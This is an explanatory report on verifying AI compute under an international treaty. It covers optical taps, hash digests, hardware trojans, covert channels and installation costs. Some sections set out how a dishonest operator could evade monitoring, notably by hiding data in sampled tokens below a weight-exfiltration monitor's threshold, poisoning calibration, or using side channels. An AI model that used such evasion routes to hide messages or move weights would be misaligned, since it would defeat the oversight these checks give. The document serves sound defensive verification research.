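Hashing and replay work only if the tap records traffic faithfully, and the prover will accept the tap only if it sends out nothing but digests. But the tap sits in the prover's building and reads some of the prover's most valuable secrets on behalf of a rival.

The verifier mainly fears auditing an incomplete or fabricated record. Cankaya's feasibility study considers a prover that routes traffic around the tap, tampers with the tap's chips or software, or drops, delays or forges digests on their way out.

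The prover mainly fears a leak, because a tap built by the verifier could hide weights or customers' data in whatever it sends back. An active tap could also change the traffic, perhaps to spoil a training run. Even if inspectors approved a trustworthy device, the verifier might swap in a counterfeit before installation, so Cankaya suggests keeping the taps under surveillance all the way to the data centre.

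Most parts of the tap need the trust of only one side:

| Component | Who must trust it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Both | Either side can examine the glass under a microscope or take samples to a laboratory |
| Receiver | Verifier | Its own supply chain, or matching results from different makers' receivers |
| Hash processor | Verifier | Its own supply chain; the prover recomputes every digest instead of trusting the processor |
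| Signing key | Verifier | Secure manufacture, and guards on site |
| Output link | Prover, for the stage that re-times digests | The prover supplies that stage, and the verifier compares the digests before and after it |
| Evaluation facility | Each side, for its own computer | The computers must agree before a verdict leaves |

The receiver is easy to overlook, but Cankaya points out that it needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and that making such a chip secure enough to satisfy even one country's security agencies takes years.

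The signing key lets the verifier confirm that a digest came from the tap. Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that attackers can alter hardware below the level of the transistor and extract keys from it. A prover with the tap's key could sign a false record.

Signatures also worry the prover, which can recompute a digest but not a signature, because it lacks the secret key. Many signature schemes use a random number, and the tap could hide data in it. A scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, such as BLS, would avoid this, because the prover could check the signature with the public key.

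### Why a chip trusted by both is so hard

The two sides could try to design a chip together and publish every detail, but they would still have to check that the finished chips match the design and do nothing else. A *hardware trojan* is a hidden change to a chip that alters what it does, and a software update can't remove it.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the defences from design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose failure would do the most damage, and giving neutral third parties a role in verification. Cankaya and colleagues draw three kinds of attack from the survey: malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, changes to the chip's doping, and a different piece of silicon swapped into the package.

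Doping silicon means adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues inserted trojans by changing the doping of existing transistors, without adding any circuitry. The modified chip has the same layout of transistors and wires as an unmodified one. Cankaya describes these trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

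An attacker may not need to change the doping. Designers assemble chips from a library of small standard circuits called cells. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026) analysed electron-microscope images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. All four contained cells that looked the same, or nearly the same, but did different things. Most were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The researchers designed a working backdoor for an open-source processor by swapping such cells.

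The smallest process had markedly more cells that look alike. This supports using older manufacturing processes for taps, although even the 90-nanometre chip had some look-alikes. The KU15P, the FPGA in Cankaya's hashing estimate, uses a 16-nanometre process. However, sharper or different imaging might distinguish some of the cells, and a designer who knows which pairs look alike can avoid them. An openly designed tap could therefore rule out this attack, but not changes to the doping.

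Imaging at this resolution also usually destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors review chip designs and test a small number of randomly selected chips. If an attacker had altered one chip in 100 and inspectors took apart 20, they would have an 18% chance of picking an altered chip, and even then they might not recognize the alteration.

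FPGAs are harder to sabotage at the factory because the saboteur doesn't know what circuit the buyer will load. The protection is incomplete because some features, such as the positions of the inputs and outputs, are fixed. Cankaya cites a network card from the German company Infodas, whose FPGA gets its circuit in a secure facility after manufacture. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET. This approval is good evidence that allies can trust such a device, but a rival of NATO would have little reason to trust it.

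### Thirty years of shared electronics for warheads

Nuclear arms control has the same problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors may want to confirm that it is genuine by measuring its radiation, but the measurements could reveal its design. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the measurements but displays only a pass or a fail. The host state has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that it contains no hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass.

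*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews about thirty years of prototypes from the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and elsewhere. Their designers aimed for simplicity, but most of the devices still relied on fairly complex hardware or software, and one ran Windows XP. None had satisfied both the host and the inspector.

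Kütt and Glaser built their own barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped the entire circuit. It is also implausible that anyone sabotaged the chip decades ago to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist. The prototype could detect subtle differences in radiation in two to three minutes.

Other researchers avoided digital electronics. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used non-electronic neutron detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a proposal by R. Scott Kemp and others for a physical counterpart of a hash function that needs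 no electronics or software.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent example, a counter built from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of the components carry the sensitive signal. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake warhead. The paper leaves open how the two sides would vet the supply of parts and authenticate the detector, cables and power supply.

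None of these solutions is fast enough for a tap. The Apple's processor runs at 1 MHz, so even if it could hash one byte per cycle, it would be 50,000 times too slow for a 400 Gbps link. But a hash is easier to check than a radiation measurement. A detector counts random events, so even untampered measurements differ slightly, whereas a block of data has exactly one correct digest. The prover has the data, so it can check every bit of the tap's output without trusting the tap. Cankaya therefore recommends giving low priority to complex chips that both rivals trust, and having each side's devices check the other's.

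### One digest's path through the gateway

The *Secure Gateway Device*, the design by Cankaya and colleagues for external links, works this way. Suppose a packet containing part of a chatbot's answer leaves the data centre, and the hashing boundary is 150 packets:

1. The gateway overwrites the header values that the sender could choose freely. The verifier's hash processor receives the payload and, once it has 150 of them, computes a digest.
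2. The digest leaves on a fibre reserved for digests. An optical splitter on this fibre gives the prover a copy.
3. The prover hashes its own copy of the 150 payloads and compares the result.
4. The digest enters a re-timing stage that the prover owns. This stage turns the light into an electrical signal, stores it briefly, and sends it on with a new laser. A message hidden in the timing or colour of the original light does not survive.
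5. A second splitter returns a copy of the re-timed digest to the verifier's hash processor, which confirms that the prover has not changed it.
6. The digest reaches the verifier, and both sides record the time.

Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent either side from interfering through its monitor leg. Because the gateway is an active tap, the prover also needs to know that the gateway isn't editing the traffic. Cankaya suggests placing splitters before and after the gateway so that the prover can compare what went in with what came out.

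The output link is too slow for anyone to steal a large model through it quickly. The 256-GPU pod in the earlier examples sends about 385,000 packets per second, for which the hash processor would output about 2,570 digests, or 82 kilobytes, per second. If a malicious hash processor replaced every digest with a piece of the 810 GB of weights in Meta's 405-billion-weight model, the transfer would take almost four months, and the prover would notice the first false digest.

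Smaller secrets are at greater risk because a single digest can hold an entire 256-bit encryption key. If the prover compares digests only after forwarding them, the key will have leaked by the time it finds a mismatch. The prover could instead have its re-timing stage hold each digest until it matches the prover's own result. But the prover could then block the record by claiming a mismatch, so the agreement would have to specify how long it may hold a digest.

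The prover's comparison does not help the verifier if the prover has secretly corrupted the hash processor. The processor could then produce digests of harmless data while a secret file passed through, and the prover would report that everything matched. Cankaya would build taps from several minimal devices with separate supply chains and compare their digests, so the prover would have to corrupt all of them in the same way to hide the file.

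### Random numbers that neither side controls

Some of the header values that the gateway overwrites have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could predict them might hijack a connection. But if one side chose the numbers, it could use them to send a message. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a *coin-flip protocol*:

1. Each side's device picks a list of random bits and keeps it secret.
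2. Each device sends the other a commitment to its list, such as a digest.
3. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their lists and check them against the commitments.
4. Both devices combine the lists with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they are the same.

If the prover picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110, the result is 1101. As long as either side picks its bits at random, all 16 results are equally likely, whatever the other side picked. The commitments are essential because without them, a prover who saw 0110 first and wanted 0000 could answer with 0110.

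The devices generate these numbers in bulk beforehand, and the gateway uses them strictly in order, so packets do not have to wait. Both sides watch the outgoing headers through splitters to confirm that the gateway used the right numbers.

The device that reveals its list last could still cheat, because it already has the result and could refuse to continue if the numbers are unfavorable. However, the other side would see the refusal, and with long lists the cheater could only reject a whole list, not a single number.

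### Guessing short messages from their digests

Guessing a message by hashing every likely candidate is called a *dictionary attack*. To work out how long a message must be to withstand one, Cankaya and colleagues assume that the verifier has a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, which computes 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If each token has *V* possible values, there are *Vⁿ* sequences of *n* tokens. The longest sequence the chip can fully search in a month is therefore

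*n* = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(*V*).

| Chips | Possible values per token | Tokens the verifier can guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 (the whole vocabulary) | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 (plausible next tokens) | 6.9 |
| 1 | 10 (highly predictable text) | 20.7 |

The first three rows are cases from the paper. They assume a faster chip than is likely, because one that hashed these longer messages would probably be 10 to 100 times slower than a Bitcoin miner. The paper recommends ten-token messages. With 1,000 plausible values per token, such a message has 10³⁰ possible sequences, which would take one chip about 160 million years to search.

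The last row applies the same formula to a verifier that uses a good language model to try the most likely continuations first. If the model narrowed each token to ten choices on average, ten tokens would have only 10 billion likely sequences, and the chip could hash them all in 50 microseconds. The paper's alternative, a hashing boundary of 100 packets with one token each, would still leave 10¹⁰⁰ likely sequences, so it is a much safer remedy.

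Cankaya and colleagues note that the verifier would also have to guess details such as timestamps, which answers carry today but future formats may omit. Even a long boundary cannot hide a file that the verifier already has if no other traffic is mixed in. The verifier could hash a publicly released model in the same way and find out whether the prover had downloaded it.

### When the two sides disagree

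If the prover claims that the tap sent a wrong digest, the digest may be an attempt to leak information, a chip may have failed, or the prover may be lying to discredit the tap. Any third computer can settle the dispute by hashing the data, but only if both sides agree on what data went in, because the tap keeps no copy of the payloads.

A sealed memory inside the gateway could preserve recent traffic as evidence. For the 256-GPU pod, ten minutes of answers would take up only about 58 GB. But the prover would have to trust the seal, because the memory would hold readable data from the prover's customers.

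The verifier also has to learn of any dispute. It would notice if digests stopped arriving, but a more informative alarm would require sending another message out of the building, with the same risks of leakage and forgery. Cankaya lists as an open question what alarm channel could withstand a hostile state.

The rules for disagreement are stricter in the evaluation facility, where Cankaya recommends at least three separate clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Splitters feed each cluster the same inputs, and nothing leaves until their outputs agree. The verifier's challenges enter through a one-way link with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other, and the prover monitors the link for light travelling backwards.

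The comparison is useful only if the clusters do not share a flaw, so they need different hardware and software. This diversity still needs testing. Cankaya cites an earlier system, SAFER PATH, which was meant to run programs on a variety of untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA.

### Faults as a hidden signal

Withholding a verdict whenever the computers disagree gives a malicious computer a way to communicate. The verifier's computer in the facility sees the prover's secrets and cannot send them out, but it can deliberately give a wrong answer, and the verifier outside will notice that no verdict arrived. Cankaya, citing the cryptographers Yen and Joye, counts this as a leak of one bit per event and proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before an investigation begins.

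That limit would have to be low, because the choice of which audits to spoil also carries information. If the facility ran 1,000 audits a year and the agreement allowed ten faults, the computer could choose among 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten audits. That is enough to convey about 78 bits, more than half of a 128-bit encryption key.

Releasing the results in batches would reduce the leak. If the facility issued ten batches of 100 verdicts and withheld a whole batch after any fault, the pattern of withheld batches could carry at most ten bits. But a single accidental fault would then delay 100 verdicts.

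### What remains to be trusted

These cross-checks remove the need for a processor that both sides trust, but both sides must still trust the shared splitters, the isolators and the enclosures that keep anyone from bypassing the taps. A fused splitter is just glass touching glass, so it has no logic that could hide a trojan. Cankaya wants any component that inspection would destroy to be easy to swap, so that either side can demand one at any time and take it to a laboratory.

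Each side must also trust its own chips. Under Cankaya's rule, a party should never trust an information-processing chip that was not made and assembled in its own country. Few states could follow that rule for a fast FPGA. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes AMD's UltraScale+ chips, so even the United States would need an exception or a different chip.

Domestic production doesn't guarantee safety either. Hicks, an expert interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, warns that spies can work in a domestic factory and that foreign governments can pressure its staff. Using several suppliers would help but would be expensive for a small state.

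The last safeguard is people, who have to watch the cables, control who enters, and make sure the devices in the racks are the ones the inspectors approved. A prover may fear that the verifier has recruited an inspector, so Cankaya suggests teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. Cankaya treats securely installing the whole system as a separate problem that still needs a specification.

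### What carries over to the scale-out network

Passive taps between pods cannot alter gradients, so the prover need not fear that the verifier will use them to poison a training run. The protected path for digests can also be used with these taps, because it is separate from the live link. The prover can recompute and re-time a tap's output without slowing down training.

A passive tap cannot rewrite headers as the gateway does, so the coin flip loses its original purpose. It would also be a poor way to choose which links to record, because it would reveal the choice to the prover's device in advance. The committed seed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for training audits would keep the choice secret until the record is closed.

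Recomputing the digests is harder here because the prover does not normally keep its gradient traffic, so it would need a copy of the same bytes to check a sample. A splitter on the monitor leg could provide one, but a 90/10 tap with an avalanche photodiode has a margin of only 1.8 to 4.8 dB on a 400G link. Splitting the monitor light equally between the two sides would reduce the margin by 3.3 dB, to between −1.5 and 1.5 dB, so the copy would be too dim whenever the laser was weak.

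The tap could regenerate the signal at full brightness before splitting it, but the other side would then have to check that stage too. If the tap stored sampled gradients instead of digests, as Cankaya suggests for cases where exact replay fails, recomputing the output would no longer be enough to protect the prover. The stored samples would need the same guards, air gap and output controls as the evaluation facility.

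## How much could pass unrecorded, through the tapped link or around it?

A prover that wants to use monitored machines in secret has to get instructions in and results out. It might hide the results in ordinary traffic on a tapped link, or send them around the tap by radio, sound or the power cables. The *covert bandwidth* is the rate at which information could pass in these ways. Baker and colleagues' tap scheme requires verified limits on side channels.

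### A ceiling instead of zero

Stopping every hidden bit is probably impossible. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal, and in one laboratory test a computer used them to send 40 bits per second out of a shielded cage. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Cankaya's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes tolerating a few kilobits per second. Defences that only have to keep leaks below that limit are much cheaper and simpler.

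At that rate, smuggling out a model would take years. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, come to 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits. At 5 kbps they would need

5.6 × 10¹¹ / 5,000 = 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about three and a half years.

Training across the gap would be even less practical. In the earlier example, each pod sends 1,500 GB of gradients every 25 seconds. Sending that much once at 5 kbps would take 76 years. Even one of Covenant-72B's compressed 2 GB updates would take 37 days.

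Text is much smaller. At 16 bits per token, 5 kbps could carry about 310 tokens per second, or 27 million a day. That is a tiny share of the 100 million tokens per second that Cankaya expects from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, but enough for a secret job with a short, valuable answer. Cankaya calculates that sending out 0.1% of such a cluster's output would require 1.6 to 3.2 Mbps. How much secret use would matter is still an open question.

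The ceiling also has to apply to the whole building, because small leaks add up. MIRI's example design encloses units of eight racks, or 576 GPUs, so a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 350 units. If each leaked 5 kbps and the prover could read all the signals separately from outside, the total would be about 1.7 Mbps. At that rate, the prover could extract the 70-billion-parameter model in less than four days.

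### Headers and timing

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for external links is an *active warden*, a device that removes a sender's opportunities to hide messages in how traffic is packaged. When a machine opens a connection, it typically picks a port number from about 28,000 values, and this choice could carry up to 15 bits. The gateway replaces the port number with a random one and keeps a table of the changes so that it can reverse them in the replies. It does the same with the arbitrary starting sequence number of a TCP connection, adjusting every later packet to match, and sets unused padding to zero.

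To remove messages hidden in packet timing, the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them in batches on a fixed schedule. The number of packets in each batch could still carry information. If the gateway collects packets for 10 milliseconds on a 100 Gbps link, up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes could arrive, so their number could convey at most log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, per batch, which is 1.9 kbps.

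Packet order could convey much more. If 1,000 connections each send one packet per window, the packets can arrive in 1,000! orders, enough to encode about 850 kbps. The design therefore fixes both the number of packets per connection and their order, so the main remaining signal is the opening and closing of connections.

The prover could also send information by cutting off an answer at a chosen token and blaming a hardware failure. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine failures a day, based on Meta's experience training Llama 3. At 13 bits per failure, the prover could send about 1 kilobit a day without exceeding the normal failure rate.

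Some outgoing data, such as temperature readings and precise timestamps, is impossible to recompute. The agreement could limit how often machines send these values and with how many digits. Cankaya estimates that with such limits, and with answers that an auditor can replay, the covert bandwidth of the external links would be roughly 100 bits per second, but calls the figures behind this estimate informed guesses at best.

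All these limits are calculations, because nobody has built the gateway. The most advanced active warden that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch from 2020. The design also doesn't stop hidden messages from coming in. Customers can send any text or image, so the prover could easily hide instructions in a prompt. A device could reword prompts without changing their meaning, but this might make the answers worse.

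### Why passive taps cannot clean the scale-out network

A passive tap cannot rewrite traffic, because the original light has already gone on to its destination. An active warden between pods could, but it would have to process up to 102.4 Tbps in each direction for the 256-link pod in the worked example. The added delay also matters. In a ring of 16 pods, holding packets for 10 milliseconds in each of the 30 rounds would lengthen the gradient exchange from 0.12 to 0.42 seconds. That might be acceptable for an exchange that happens once every 25 seconds, but not for exchanges that happen in every layer.

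Headers on these links could carry a lot of hidden data. In the worked example, each pod sends about 15 million full packets per second on average. If we assume the sender could freely choose 16 bits in each header, each pod's headers could carry about 230 Mbps of hidden data. The low-communication training run described earlier needed only 128 Mbps per rack.

The agreement could require fixed values in those fields. A passive tap could not stop a prover from breaking this rule, but it could record headers along with its random samples, which would expose violations. According to Cankaya, keeping the headers would roughly triple the storage required.

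The light could also carry a second signal, for example at a wavelength that the tap's receiver does not detect. To prevent this, the verifier could convert all outgoing light to an electrical signal and retransmit it with its own lasers. MIRI estimates that this would take a handful of transceivers for a pod used only for inference and hundreds for a pod used for pretraining, where they would cost a few percent as much as the pod's servers.

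### Hidden messages in a model's answers

The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues identify is through the model's output text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. A tampered server could hide a message in an answer by sometimes picking a different plausible token, and the answer would still read normally.

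If an auditor replays the prompt with the same seed, most of these substitutions show up as mismatches. But an auditor who cannot replay the computation exactly must accept some mismatches from rounding, and the prover can hide its message among them.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much room this leaves for hidden data. They studied a thief who has taken over a company's server, but a dishonest operator could use the same method. They generated answers to 500 real chatbot prompts with models of up to 30 billion parameters, then counted how many tokens their check would accept at each position. If it accepts *k* tokens, the choice among them conveys at most log₂(*k*) bits.

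For a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total was below 0.5% of what unchecked text could carry. The model has about 152,000 possible tokens, so an unchecked token can carry about 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues therefore put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

The 0.1-bit figure comes from a measurement on one model. The 40 Mbps figure is a worst-case estimate that assumes the cluster is fully used and the prover controls every answer. That rate is 8,000 times the 5 kbps ceiling and enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

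Answers sent to customers might also carry enough data for training across several sites. If the operator served customers with half the cluster and secretly trained with the other half, the answers could carry 20 Mbps. At that rate, one of Covenant-72B's 2 GB updates would take about 13 minutes to send, less than the 20 minutes its participants worked between exchanges.

The false-positive rate is somewhat uncertain, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their introduction. If errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a falsely flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, and nearly all would at 1%.

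*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests a monitor that combines weak evidence from many answers. The monitor keeps a running score that rises when an answer contains a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily, and falls otherwise. Its threshold limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

Even without tampering, between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch across the four models, so the monitor had to tolerate some mismatches. When the tampered server did not have the seed, it leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor typically caught it within 6 to 14 answers. A server that had the seed could confine its changes to near-ties. The monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B within 250 answers, but it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B,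 which would amount to 12 Mbps across the cluster above.

Checking more than 250 answers would help only if the leak pushed mismatches above the monitor's baseline. That baseline is also harder to establish under a treaty. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set it using answers from a trusted server, but a dishonest prover could add noise during calibration to raise the baseline and hide a later leak.

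Exact replay would be better, since the auditor could then treat any mismatch as suspicious. Cankaya's bit-exact method and DeepSeek's repeatable software suggest that this is practical for inference. The seed would have to come from outside the prover's control, because the prover could otherwise encode a message in its choice of seed.

Where exact replay is impossible, Cankaya and colleagues suggest letting the gateway help choose each token. The server would send the gateway the scores of about 50 likely tokens, and the gateway would add enough noise to hide the rounding differences before choosing one. They expect this to delay each token by only microseconds, but nobody has tested it.

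### The physical limit on a hidden signal

If the prover sends data around the tap, the verifier has nothing to replay. But physics limits how fast any signal can carry information. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, the maximum rate in bits per second is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal at the receiver, and *N* is the power of the noise. No encoding can beat this limit, however clever it is.

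The verifier can lower the limit by weakening the signal or adding noise. To hold a radio band 1 GHz wide to 1 kbps, *S*/*N* must be no more than 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ (−62 dB). The signal must therefore be at least about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

Some metal enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB in tests. A rack of accelerators needs openings for air, water, power and fibre, so MIRI does not expect a cheap enclosure to do as well and adds a jammer inside it. The verifier also installs a receiver to detect hidden signals. Because the verifier generates the noise, its receiver can subtract it, while the prover's cannot. Experimenters have removed 39 dB of known noise this way with ordinary radios. A prover who transmits more strongly to overcome the jammer is easier to detect.

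The survey collects these laboratory results for different kinds of signal:

| Channel | Measured rate | Equipment | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100 kbps through 15 cm of concrete | Ordinary memory chips | Metal enclosure, jammer, receiver |
| Sound in air | 800 kbps at 0.7 m | Special transducers | Metal sheets, vents with right-angle turns |
| Vibration in solids | 17 Mbps through 6 cm of steel | Special transducers | Air gaps between racks, soft mounts |
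| Power cables | 1 kbps | Software alone | Filters, added noise |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 Mbps through layers of steel and water | Special transducers | A tank where the water falls through air |

Most of these measurements were made over short distances in careful laboratory set-ups, so a prover might not achieve the same rates in a crowded server hall. Purpose-built equipment could exceed some of them, though. Household power-line modems, for example, already reach several megabits per second. The survey's figure for signals in hidden optical fibre, also megabits per second, is an estimate.

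The threat also looks larger than it did a month before the survey. In April 2026, Cankaya considered physical side channels a negligible risk at a site with some basic defences, and cited a rate of about 1 kbps at three metres for radio signals from memory chips. The rate in the table is 100 times as high, also without a special transmitter.

Power cables are the hardest to block, because a filter has to let the mains current through. Commercial filters typically also pass signals up to several kilohertz. A 10 kHz band could carry 10 kbps if signal and noise were equally strong, so the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit could carry 640 kbps. MIRI estimates that added noise could reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. At 50 bits per second each, the cables would still use 3.2 kbps of a 5 kbps allowance.

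### Inspecting the servers

Most of the faster channels need hardware that has no business in a server, such as an ultrasonic transducer. Inspectors can open servers without warning, X-ray parts and compare them with known good ones, or take a few away to dismantle. The formula for sampling records, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that *n* random inspections find hidden hardware, where *p* is the share of servers that contain it. For a site with 25,000 eight-GPU servers, the results are:

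| Servers examined | 10% altered | 1% altered | One server altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 459 | More than 99.9% | 99% | 1.8% |

If inspectors miss hidden hardware half the time, examining 459 servers when 1% are altered gives a 90% chance of detection instead of 99%.

Inspection therefore works well against a prover who has altered many servers, but poorly against one who needs only a single transmitter. That transmitter could send out results from every machine that can reach it over the internal network. The verifier would have to rely on shielding and sensors to limit what the transmitter could send.

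### What the defences might cost

MIRI estimates that the materials for an eight-rack unit would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers make suitable power filters to order, largely by hand, so the survey's figure for the cost of mass production is a guess.

The survey took three weeks and relied on published work. Nobody has built the combined system or asked a team of attackers to defeat it, so the cost and the ceiling of a few kilobits per second are estimates. The cost estimate leaves out guards and inspections. At the survey's price of $4 million per rack, dismantling ten racks could destroy $40 million of equipment.

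## What would installation cost, and what limits its speed?

The parts for taps on the external links, the storage network and the links between pods would cost at most a few percent of the data centre's price. Cankaya bases the estimates on Colossus 1, a 200,000-GPU site that xAI built for about $9.3 billion, including land and utilities, or about $12 million for each of its 781 pods of 256 GPUs. Under a worldwide agreement, the supply of optical parts would probably limit installation more than their price would.

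### The parts, link by link

**External links.** The site would send about 600 Gbps of answers to customers. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for file transfers and other traffic, which gives 60 Tbps. Hashing that much traffic would take 150 FPGAs that handle 400 Gbps each, costing $750,000 at $5,000 apiece. Because the taps are active, they also need 300 transceivers (the modules that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each, or $135,000. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01% of the site's price. If a suitable FPGA cost three times as much and every tap used three of them as a cross-check, the total would still be below 0.1%.

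Reliability matters more than the price of the parts, because a failed active tap cuts the pod off from its customers. At 385,000 tokens per second and Cankaya's price of $2 per million tokens, a pod earns about $66,500 a day. Its share of the tap hardware costs about $1,130, so a 25-minute outage would lose about as much revenue as the pod's share of the hardware costs.

**Storage network.** Cankaya puts the cost of these taps at 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost in the main text, but at 0.6% to 0.75% in an appendix. The listed parts support the lower figure. Each pod needs $15,000 to $30,000 of FPGAs, plus $20,000 of purpose-built receivers or $30,000 of standard transceivers. The total is $35,000 to $60,000, or 0.3% to 0.5% of $12 million. The appendix figure fits only if it already includes about $40,000 for replacing multimode transceivers with single-mode ones, but the text presents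 that as an extra cost.

**Between pods.** Cankaya budgets $10,000 to $15,000 for an optical switch that picks one of a pod's 256 links, and $5,000 for an FPGA. A receiver or amplifier and the splices bring the upper estimate to $25,000, or 0.2% of the pod's price. If the links are multimode, the operator would also have to replace 512 transceivers. Twin modules, which each replace two transceivers, cost $585 apiece, so the 256 needed would add about $150,000. The total would then be about 1.5% of the pod's price, the top of Cankaya's range for the scale-out network.

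| Links tapped | Parts per pod | Share of pod's price | Total for Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | $1,130 | 0.01% | $0.9 million |
| Storage | $35,000–60,000 | 0.3–0.5% | $27–47 million |
| Storage, with new transceivers | $72,000–97,000 | 0.6–0.8% | $57–76 million |
| Between pods | $25,000 | 0.2% | $20 million |
| Between pods, with new transceivers | $175,000 | 1.5% | $137 million |

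A full set would cost $48 million to $214 million, or 0.5% to 2.3% of the price of the site. But two part counts look too low. The 64 storage receivers can read the full capacity of the storage ports in only one direction, so recording both loads and saves would take 128. Selecting one eight-fibre DR4 link also takes eight optical switches instead of one. With these corrections, the full set would cost about 1.2% to 3.4% of the price of the site.

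That cost may still be acceptable. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping it below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%. An operator could also save money by choosing single-mode transceivers when buying a cluster, which adds about 0.1% to the cluster's cost, compared with about 1% for switching to them later.

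### Labour, downtime and audits

The estimates cover materials only. They leave out guards, inspections, installation, the evaluation facility and the shielded enclosures around the racks. MIRI estimates that the materials for those enclosures would add roughly as much to the cost as the storage taps.

Fitting the splitters could take a lot of labour. With eight splitters per link and two splices per splitter, a pod with 256 DR4 links would need 4,096 splices. Assuming five minutes per splice, one pod would take about 340 hours of work, and the whole site would take 130 technicians a full year. Factory-made cables with built-in splitters would move most of this work off site, and some machines can splice several fibres at once.

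Every link also has to be disconnected while a technician fits the splitter. If xAI spreads the cost of Colossus 1 over five years, each day the site sits idle costs about $5.1 million, almost six times the price of the external taps. Technicians could avoid stopping the whole site by working on a few pods at a time or during planned maintenance.

Over the life of a cluster, the audits would probably cost more than the taps. Training is slower when it must be exactly repeatable, and replay can take about a tenth as much accelerator time as the original run if the prover rarely saves the weights.

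### Enough parts for the world's clusters

Cankaya also estimates how many parts a global treaty would need. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the computing power of the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s. Cankaya starts from that figure, which comes to about 58,600 pods of 256 H100s each. However, Cankaya's totals include 390,600 optical switches at one per pod, which corresponds to 100 million H100s, the level Cankaya gives for 2027. The published totals are therefore nearly seven times too high for the stock Cankaya says they describe.

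The stock in late 2026 lies between the two. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it ended that year at 15 million H100-equivalents, about 10 million of them were new. Epoch AI also reports that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add about 25 million and bring the total to roughly 40 million.

Dividing 40 million H100-equivalents by 256 would overstate the number of pods, because H100-equivalents measure computing power and one chip can count as more than one. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The number of chips is a better guide to the taps needed, since network speeds are growing more slowly than computing power. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* quotes a New York Times article of July 2026 that puts the total at about 20 million AI chips, enough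 for about 78,000 pods.

Optical switches are the scarcest part. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and the market analysts LightCounting forecast more than 50,000 a year by 2029. If a treaty took all of that larger output, equipping every pod would take this long:

| Accelerators covered | Pods | One switch per pod | Eight switches per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
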